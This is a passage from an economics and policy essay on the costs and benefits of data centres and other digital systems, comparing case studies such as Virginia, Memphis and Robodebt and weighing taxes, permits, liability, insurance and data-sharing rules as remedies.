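Virginia has more data centres than any other American state. The state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (2024), estimated in *Data Centers in Virginia* that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. Most of this comes from construction. A typical large building needs up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it is running.

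The auditors found that the main tax exemption for data centres cost Virginia $928 million in the 2023 financial year, and that such exemptions had returned about 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar given up. Some counties still do very well because they can tax the buildings and equipment. In one of them, data centres provide almost a third of local revenue. A county can therefore profit from a new data centre while taxpayers elsewhere in Virginia pay for the incentive that attracted it.

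The auditors concluded that data centres were then paying their share of the cost of electricity. They also forecast that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040, because the state would need many new power plants and lines. The first finding is about how utilities divide existing costs and the second is about future costs, so both sides of the debate can quote the study accurately.

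Air pollution is the main dispute near Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has built the data centres Colossus and Colossus 2. It installed gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power quickly. In June 2025, contractors for the city tested the air near the first site and reported no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants they measured. Environmental lawyers objected that the tests lasted only two days and left out ozone. *Time* magazine reported that year that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, had found a 79% rise in peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site. The two findings are compatible, because a rise in peaks can matter for someone with asthma but does not show how much the average resident breathes in over a year.

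The turbines for Colossus 2 stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed and run 27 turbines there without the required permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The alleged emissions exceed 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). State regulators had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit.

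The Justice Department tried to end the case by arguing that such private lawsuits are unconstitutional. Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports that a federal judge rejected that argument on 19 October 2026 and also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. No court has yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Supporters of the Memphis project point to jobs, tax revenue and investment. The city council voted to spend a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI in neighbourhoods within five miles of the first site. This directs some of the gain to people who live with the pollution, but not to residents of Southaven, which is in another state. Muller's national estimate of the damage from data centres would not capture their exposure, because it uses average emissions from each region's grid.

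### The same questions for all five

| | Robodebt | NHS COVID-19 app | Rent-setting software | AlphaFold database | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained | Taxpayers, in theory: $14 a year each | People spared infection: 4,200 to 8,700 deaths prevented in 2020 | Landlords: $1.3bn to $3.8bn a year | Over 3 million users | Operators, their customers, builders and some local governments |
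| Who lost | 433,000 people, who faced average demands of $4,100 | People who isolated after 1.7 million alerts in 2020 | Tenants of over 4 million homes: $25 to $70 a month each | Few known losers | Irish households: about €40 a year each. Neighbours near Memphis: disputed |
| How the harm came to light | Legal advice, tribunals, then a Royal Commission | Published counts of alerts | Journalists | Laboratory checks of predictions | Academics, campaigners and lawyers |
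| How anyone weighed it beforehand | Cabinet did not hear about the legal risk | Mainly as a question of privacy | As a merger between two companies | Experts advised on misuse | Ireland studied benefits more closely than costs |
| What followed | Refunds and two settlements | Fewer alerts and wider access to support payments | Payments to tenants and limits on data | Wider free access | A lawsuit near Memphis, still undecided |
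| Did anyone check the predicted benefit? | Only after the scheme had failed | Yes, within five months | Landlords could check their own revenue | Partly, through research output | In Virginia, yes. In Ireland, mostly through models |

### Why some harms took years to establish

Robodebt lasted more than four years, even though its victims faced large demands and knew about them at once, so the size of each person's loss does not explain the delays. Many victims challenged their debts at a tribunal and won. The department did not appeal, so no court made a ruling that would have forced it to stop using averaging for everyone else, and the scheme continued to raise thousands more debts.

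Tenants, by contrast, could not tell a coordinated rent increase from an ordinary one, because only RealPage and the landlords knew which data had produced it. A tenant who compared rents nearby might have found her own rent reasonable, since competing landlords were using the same software.

In both cases, the people who held the evidence benefited from the system or had staked their reputations on it. Outsiders had to obtain the evidence through legal powers or inside sources, and each disclosure led to more claims. The Royal Commission's documents supported a second settlement almost five times as large as the first, although the victims and their losses were mostly the same.

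The effect on Irish electricity bills took years to establish for a different reason. A household's bill does not show what the price would have been with fewer data centres, and estimating that price required hourly market data and a model of which power plants would have run. By the time researchers had finished, households had already paid most or all of the €715 million.

Near Memphis, the delay came from the decision that xAI's turbines did not need permits. A permit application would have required xAI to estimate the turbines' emissions before running them, and residents could have challenged the figures. Without an application, residents had to gather evidence about a plant that was already operating.

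The app's designers did better because they expected to need evidence. The app reported basic totals from the start, and researchers could use them without identifying users. But researchers could learn far more from the totals about infections than about lost wages. An income-weighted analysis would require the number of people on low incomes who isolated, which can't be determined from this data.

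### Predictions and what happened to them

The app is the only one of the five deployments for which researchers promptly measured the main predicted public benefit, in the same terms used to justify the app. But the evaluation team included scientists who had proposed this kind of app and advised the government on it. The team used two methods whose results could have contradicted each other, which offers some protection against bias. The estimates differ by a factor of two, but both show a substantial benefit.

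The $1.7 billion in savings predicted in the Robodebt proposal was a transfer from claimants to taxpayers, and would have been even if every debt had been genuine. It did not measure the possible benefits to society, which were fairer treatment of honest claimants and less fraud in future.

Landlords had the incentive and the data to check whether the software increased their revenue, but the matching loss to tenants went unmeasured for years. In the AlphaFold evaluation, the unmeasured effect is a public benefit. Researchers know that the database changed what scientists produce, but nobody has yet shown how much this has improved health.

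The quality of the evidence on data centres depends on who asked for it and what they asked. Virginia's legislature told its auditors to examine costs as well as benefits, and they reported figures that were awkward for both supporters and opponents. Ireland's enterprise department asked mainly about benefits, and academics who oppose further expansion then added up the costs. The two Irish reports are more useful together than either is alone, but subtracting one total from the other would be a mistake because they use different counterfactuals and some of the same money counts as a gain in one and a loss in the other.

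Five cases cannot show how often such systems do harm or how often forecasts fail. These five are unusually well documented, in most instances because a court, a journalist or a public body investigated them. A scheme similar to Robodebt that wrongly charged only 2,000 people might never have led to a Royal Commission.

One of the disputed forecasts can soon be tested. KPMG expects Ireland's data centre capacity to grow by only 19% between 2025 and 2030, because it counts only projects that already have contracts for a grid connection. If employment in the six sectors grows normally over those years, the warning about 94,000 jobs will look exaggerated. If employment stalls, researchers will still have to separate the effect of scarce computing capacity from other influences on the Irish economy.

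## Reducing the harms and increasing the benefits

Internalising an externality means making whoever causes it bear its cost or receive its benefit. Governments can do this with taxes, tradable permits, liability for damage and subsidies, or they can restrict a system directly. The right choice depends mainly on what officials can measure, and when. They can measure a data centre's electricity use as it happens, but they can't measure in advance the harm an AI model might do if a criminal uses it to attack a hospital.

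### Taxes on measurable harm

A tax works best on a harm that is continuous and easy to measure. In Pigou's theory, the rate should equal the marginal external cost. In the routing example, a tax of £3 a van would cut subscribers from seven to four, the best number. It would also raise £12 a day, exactly enough to compensate the residents if the council gave them the money.

Virginia now has a tax of roughly this kind. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centres 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use between July 2026 and July 2028. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The industry reaches that cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and using more electricity than that doesn't increase its combined tax bill.

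Muller's estimate of average pollution damage from American data centres works out at 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost nine times the new tax rate, although the marginal damage in Virginia could be higher or lower. Lawmakers also kept the industry's exemption from sales tax until 2035, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026). The Virginia League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, puts the cost of that exemption at $2.1 billion in 2025, about three times what the new tax should raise.

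Electricity use is also an imperfect proxy for pollution. Haner objects in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* that the tax is the same whatever the source of the power, so it gives operators no reason to choose a cleaner one. A tax on emissions at the power station would give them a reason, and no one would have to judge whether a data centre's solar contract adds to the supply of solar power or just leaves other customers with power from coal.

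Several members of Congress want federal taxes on AI. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes proposals that range from a tax on data centres' energy to a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centres and an end to some of their existing tax breaks (Becker, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, 2026). Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) also lists taxes on chips, data, AI companies' revenue and automation.

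What officials choose to tax determines how companies can avoid paying.

| What is taxed | Main gap |
|---|---|
| Tokens sold to users | Leaves out the computing used to train models |
| Purchases of cloud computing | Companies can build their own data centres |
| Data centres' electricity or water | Includes uses unrelated to AI, and treats all locations alike |
| Unusually high profits | Gives companies little reason to cause less harm |

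Faivre and Cen discuss all four gaps. They point out, for example, that using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so a uniform tax would be too low in some places and too high in others.

A bill by Senator Mark Kelly uses a worse proxy. Leahey (2026) criticises the bill for putting a price on "computational processing" but measuring that processing in units of 10 kilobytes of data. A five-megabyte photograph contains 500 units, while a five-kilobyte mathematical proof contains half a unit, even if an AI model needed hours of computing to find the proof.

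Some of these taxes have purposes other than reducing harm. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the token tax in a September 2026 bill would pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly as automation spreads. Such a tax does not need to match any particular harm, but its supporters cannot then defend the rate as making AI companies pay for the damage they cause. Faivre and Cen note that tax revenue does not reach the people harmed unless a legislature reserves it for them.

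Companies may also relocate to avoid the tax. The data centre described earlier, with 10 MW of equipment, would pay Virginia about $740,000 a year. If it moved to a state where each megawatt-hour caused $20 more damage, it would avoid the tax but cause about $1.3 million more damage a year.

A tax can also discourage uses that benefit other people. Suppose an AI query causes 1p of pollution damage but contributes to medical research worth 3p to people who pay nothing for it. Researchers already make too few such queries, and a 1p tax would reduce the number further. It is usually better to keep the tax and subsidise the research separately, because an exemption would remove the researchers' reason to save electricity.

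### Tradable permits

With tradable permits, a government decides how much of a harmful activity to allow, and companies buy and sell the right to carry it out. Permits fix the quantity and leave the price uncertain, while a tax does the reverse.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for the power that companies use to run AI models. Training would be exempt, because they fear that limiting it would damage research. They prefer permits to a broad electricity tax, such as an earlier proposal for 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which they say would penalise data centres that use clean energy and encourage companies to leave. To discourage relocation, the government would give the permits away each year using the formula

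allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of calculations a company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need for each calculation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but officials could raise it for companies that use clean energy and lower it for those that use fossil fuels.

Suppose the benchmark is one unit of power per million calculations, and two companies each perform 100 million, so each receives 100 allowances. The one that needs 0.8 units per million has 20 left to sell, and the one that needs 1.3 has to buy 30. Both therefore gain from becoming more efficient.

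Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would also perform fewer calculations. In their model, the number falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), where a is the cost of a calculation, b is the price of a permit for it and k describes how performance improves with computing. If k is 1 and the permit costs as much as the calculation, the number falls by 29%.

This proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, but under the formula they grow with its output. Once the allocation catches up with output, the efficient company in the example receives one allowance for each additional million calculations and uses only 0.8, so it profits from doing more calculations. The scheme would reward efficiency without capping total power use or pollution. A government that wanted a cap would have to fix the total number of allowances, and companies would then have more reason to move abroad.

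Neither permits nor taxes suit harms such as discrimination, which nobody should be allowed to buy the right to cause.

### Liability when people disagree about the risk

Liability makes a company pay for damage after it happens. It suits rare harms because officials do not have to predict the damage, only establish how large it was and who caused it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proves that charging a developer for the actual harm leads to the best decisions about testing and release, provided the developer and the regulator agree about the risks.

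Making developers liable for the harm they cause can fail if they underestimate the risk. Suppose releasing an AI model would earn £100 million but has a 10% chance of doing £2 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is £200 million, so the model should not be released. A developer who believes the chance is only 2% expects to pay £40 million in compensation and releases it.

Charging £200 million in advance would prevent this release. Taxes are less effective at getting developers to run the right amount of testing. A trial with a few users exposes those users and others to harm, but it may reveal whether a wider release is safe. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance that a trial produces useful information is (users / κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes success certain. The best size for the trial is

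users = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the population. Λ is the information's value per member of the population, divided by the net harm expected from each trial user.

Suppose the population is one million, κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5. Each trial user causes £1 of expected net harm, and the information is worth 1p per person, or £10,000 in total. The best trial has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of success, so it produces £5,000 of expected value for £2,500 of expected harm. A developer who thinks the information is worth twice as much would use 10,000 users. Success would be certain, but the £10,000 of expected harm would cancel out the benefit.

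A tax could discourage the larger trial, but the right rate depends on how optimistic the developer is, and developers can lie about their beliefs to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the number of trial users, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will want to use the full number allowed. Anthropic, an AI company, voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group first.

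The proof applies to taxes with a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated tax or subsidy, with a jump at the right number of users, would work equally well. More importantly, they judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator exaggerates the danger and the developer is right, the same policy blocks a useful system. A trial also doesn't help if the release cannot be undone. The regulator then has to compare the expected benefit and harm at once.

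### When the loss is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with £1 billion of assets expects to earn £100 million from a model that has a 1% chance of causing £50 billion of damage. The expected damage is £500 million, but the developer expects to pay only £10 million, because it would go bankrupt after the first £1 billion. It will release the model even if it agrees with the regulator about the risk, and increasing its legal liability to £500 billion would not change that decision.

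Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer covers the whole loss. A fair premium for £50 billion of cover would be £500 million, so the developer would drop the model. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's precautions and charge less if they were good. But if the law required only £2 billion of cover, the fair premium would be £20 million and the release would still be profitable.

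Full insurance against AI harms may be impossible to buy. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are none for an AI-enabled pandemic. They also rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, but a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have already been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. In the most extreme cases, such as the loss of human control over AI, there might be no insurers or claimants left.

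These risks therefore require decisions before release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing and approval still work when liability is limited, while a tax on expected harm leads to the right final release decision but the wrong amount of testing.

Liability is still useful for smaller harms, which a developer can afford to pay for. Bornstein and Bedi describe a 2025 proposal that would protect AI companies from lawsuits over misuse if they met safety standards set by private bodies under government supervision. The proposal could improve precautions against disasters, but it would also remove liability for smaller harms, where liability works best.

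### Controlling deployment but not security

Some harms depend both on how widely an organisation uses a system and on how well it protects it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that gives an AI system access to its data and software. The company chooses the extent of deployment, α, and its spending on defence, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

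Here θ is the system's capability, μ is how well the company is organised to use it and λ is the severity of a security breach. The first two terms are the gains from using AI minus the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage to the company. Breaches of more capable systems do more damage because companies tend to give those systems wider access.

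A breach also harms outsiders, such as customers whose records leak. Choi assumes that they lose e times as much as the company and defines welfare as profit minus their losses. If λθ is large enough for some defence to be worthwhile, deployment is

- θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) if the company decides everything
- θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + e)λθ) if a regulator sets both deployment and defence
- θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ) if a regulator sets deployment and the company sets defence

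In the financial services example, θ and μ are both 2, λ is 1.25 and e is 1. The formulas then give these results.

| Who decides | Deployment | Defence per unit of deployment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sets both | 1.84 | 0.58 | −1.22 |
| Regulator sets deployment only | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Regulator sets both | 0.53 | 1.24 | 0.14 |

Without regulation, the company makes a profit but harms outsiders by more than it gains. A regulator who controls only AI deployment can prevent most of this loss, but has to cut deployment by 86% because the company still spends too little on defence. Controlling that spending as well would allow twice as much deployment and produce more than four times the welfare.

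This matters because it is easier to check whether a bank uses an AI system than whether it has secured the system properly. Liability could solve the problem without inspections, because a bank that had to pay for outsiders' losses, and could afford to, would choose the bottom row of the table.

Limiting what the system can access also helps. If stricter access controls lowered λ from 1.25 to 0.8, the best level of deployment for a regulator who could not control defence would rise from 0.26 to 1.21. A security rule can therefore reduce harm and also increase the use of AI.

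The figures are only illustrations. Choi based λ on average breach costs in each industry but assumed the values of e. The model's measure of welfare also leaves out any benefit to customers beyond what they pay, so it may make restrictions look better than they are.

### Collective rules for many small interactions

Nobody can negotiate with or sue every organisation that handles their data. Cuquet and colleagues recommended moving from individual consent to collective decisions, while letting individuals claim compensation if something goes wrong. They also wanted designers to settle more questions in advance through standard solutions. For example, a phone maker can decide once that torch apps may not read contact lists, instead of asking each user.

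The disadvantage is that one rule cannot suit everyone. Someone who cares much more about privacy than most people do may lose a choice she would have used.

The BYTE researchers also recommended changes to four areas of European law. The European Union has since adopted some of them.

| Recommendation | What EU law does |
|---|---|
| Protect trade secrets | A 2016 directive protects them throughout the EU |
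| Let people mine copyrighted text and data | A 2019 directive allows it, but owners can opt out unless the purpose is scientific research |
| Make collective copyright licences easier | The 2019 directive lets countries extend them to owners who have not signed up |
| Abolish the special property right in databases | The right remains, but the Data Act excludes data generated by connected products |
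| Replace consent with collective mechanisms and strengthen data protection authorities | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strengthened the authorities but kept consent |
| Prevent discrimination at the design stage | The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, on the same delayed timetable as its impact assessments |

This overlap is not evidence that the project influenced the law. The EU adopted both the trade secrets directive and the GDPR in 2016, before the project published its final report, *Big data for good*.

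Later research supports these doubts about consent. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that fewer than 12% met basic legal requirements. In an experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points, so consent given through these pop-ups reveals little about what people want.

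Stricter rules also had a drawback. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been useless or intrusive, so the count alone does not show whether users were worse off.

The copyright exceptions have helped research more clearly than they have helped commercial AI. In 2024, a Hamburg court allowed a non-profit organisation to copy a photograph while compiling an AI training dataset. In 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, and the data-mining exception did not cover memorisation.

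Trade secret protection can make discrimination harder to find, because a company may refuse to explain how its software makes decisions. The EU's highest court limited such refusals in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### Agreements and tariffs for local harm

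Bargaining is more realistic when the harm is local. A town and a data centre developer can easily find each other, and the town often controls planning permission. In a community benefits agreement, the developer makes binding promises, such as limits on noise, jobs for residents or annual payments, in return for local support.

Suppose a data centre would cost 200 neighbours £1,500 a year each in noise and earn its developer £5 million a year. Any annual payment to the neighbours between £300,000 and £5 million would leave both sides better off. But if the council negotiates without the neighbours, it might accept £100,000 for a new sports hall. People outside the council's area may get nothing, as with the Southaven residents who live near xAI's turbines.

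Companies also make promises without a contract. In January 2026, Microsoft pledged to pay enough for electricity that its American data centres would not raise other customers' bills, to replenish more water than they use and not to ask towns for lower property taxes. Such a pledge can cover many towns, but residents have no agreement to enforce if the company backs out.

Electricity tariffs deal with the narrower problem of unused capacity. Faivre and Cen describe a tariff in Ohio under which large new data centres must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. A data centre that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW, so other customers have much less unused capacity to pay for. After regulators approved the tariff in 2025, the capacity requested by data centre projects waiting to connect to AEP Ohio's network fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW.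 Many of the dropped requests had probably been speculative, and the utility might otherwise have built capacity for them.

The tariff does not compensate households when higher demand raises the market price of power, which was the main cost in the Irish estimates. Virginia's tax does not do so automatically either, because the money goes to the state, and household bills will fall only if the state spends some of it on reducing them. Virginia's governor nevertheless said that the compromise would ensure the industry "does not drive up costs for Virginia families", according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

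### Increasing the benefits

When data benefits people who do not pay for it, the holder has too little reason to share it. Public funding can correct this. No single price could cover the £900 annual cost of the digital map described earlier, but if the government pays for the map and makes it free, three firms gain a total of £1,200. That value is hard to establish, though, because firms that do not have to pay have a reason to exaggerate how much they need the map.

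Some of the best evidence on open data comes from Landsat, NASA's satellite imaging programme. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) compares regions that had usable images early with regions that got them years later because of clouds and technical faults. The images nearly doubled the rate of major gold discoveries and raised the share made by smaller companies from about 10% to 25%. Open data can therefore help new firms compete with established ones. The study does not account for any pollution from the additional mines, so it measures a private benefit rather than the total effect on society.

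Restricting data can also hold back research. When the human genome was being sequenced, the company Celera charged for access to some genes until a public project sequenced them too, while other genes were free from the start. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20–30%. The effect continued after the data became free. However, Celera's involvement may have sped up the sequencing, and the comparison between genes does not capture that benefit.

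Governments can open their own data, but much of the most useful data belongs to companies. The BYTE researchers proposed persuading large companies to release some of it. The EU later went further with the Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025. A farmer who buys a connected tractor can now have its data sent to an independent repairer instead of relying on the manufacturer for repairs. The manufacturer may charge the repairer a reasonable fee, so it still has some reason to collect the data.

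There is more evidence from open banking, which requires banks to share a customer's data with another firm if the customer asks. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) found in *Customer data access and fintech entry* that investment in financial technology firms rose in countries that adopted open banking. In Britain, it helped small businesses form relationships with new lenders. But their model predicts higher prices for some people who value their privacy, because lenders may treat a refusal to share data as a bad sign. A duty to share data can therefore create a new data externality, and governments may need to limit what firms can infer from a refusal.

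The table lists what officials or negotiators need to know to use each instrument, and how it typically fails.

| Instrument | Information it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on harm | The marginal external cost, and a measurable activity that tracks it | The proxy is poor, or the activity moves elsewhere |
| Tradable permits | An acceptable total, and each company's use | Free permits grow with output, so there is no real cap |
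| Liability | Who caused the damage, and how much | Victims cannot prove their case, or the company cannot pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The probability and size of the loss | Insurers exclude the largest risks |
| Testing and approval | Trial results that predict the effects of wider use | The regulator misjudges the risk, or the harm is irreversible |
| Limits on deployment | How widely a company uses a system, and how well it defends it | Defence stays weak, so useful deployment is lost |
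| Collective rules and design standards | Which uses of data most people would accept | People with unusual preferences lose their choice |
| Community benefits agreement | The local harm, and the developer's gain | The people harmed are not at the table |
| Electricity tariff | The cost of capacity built for each customer | Households still pay higher market prices |
| Open data and public funding | The value to people who pay nothing | Money goes to data of little use, or privacy suffers |
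| Data-sharing duty | Which data others need, and what it costs to supply | Holders collect less, or people who refuse to share pay more |
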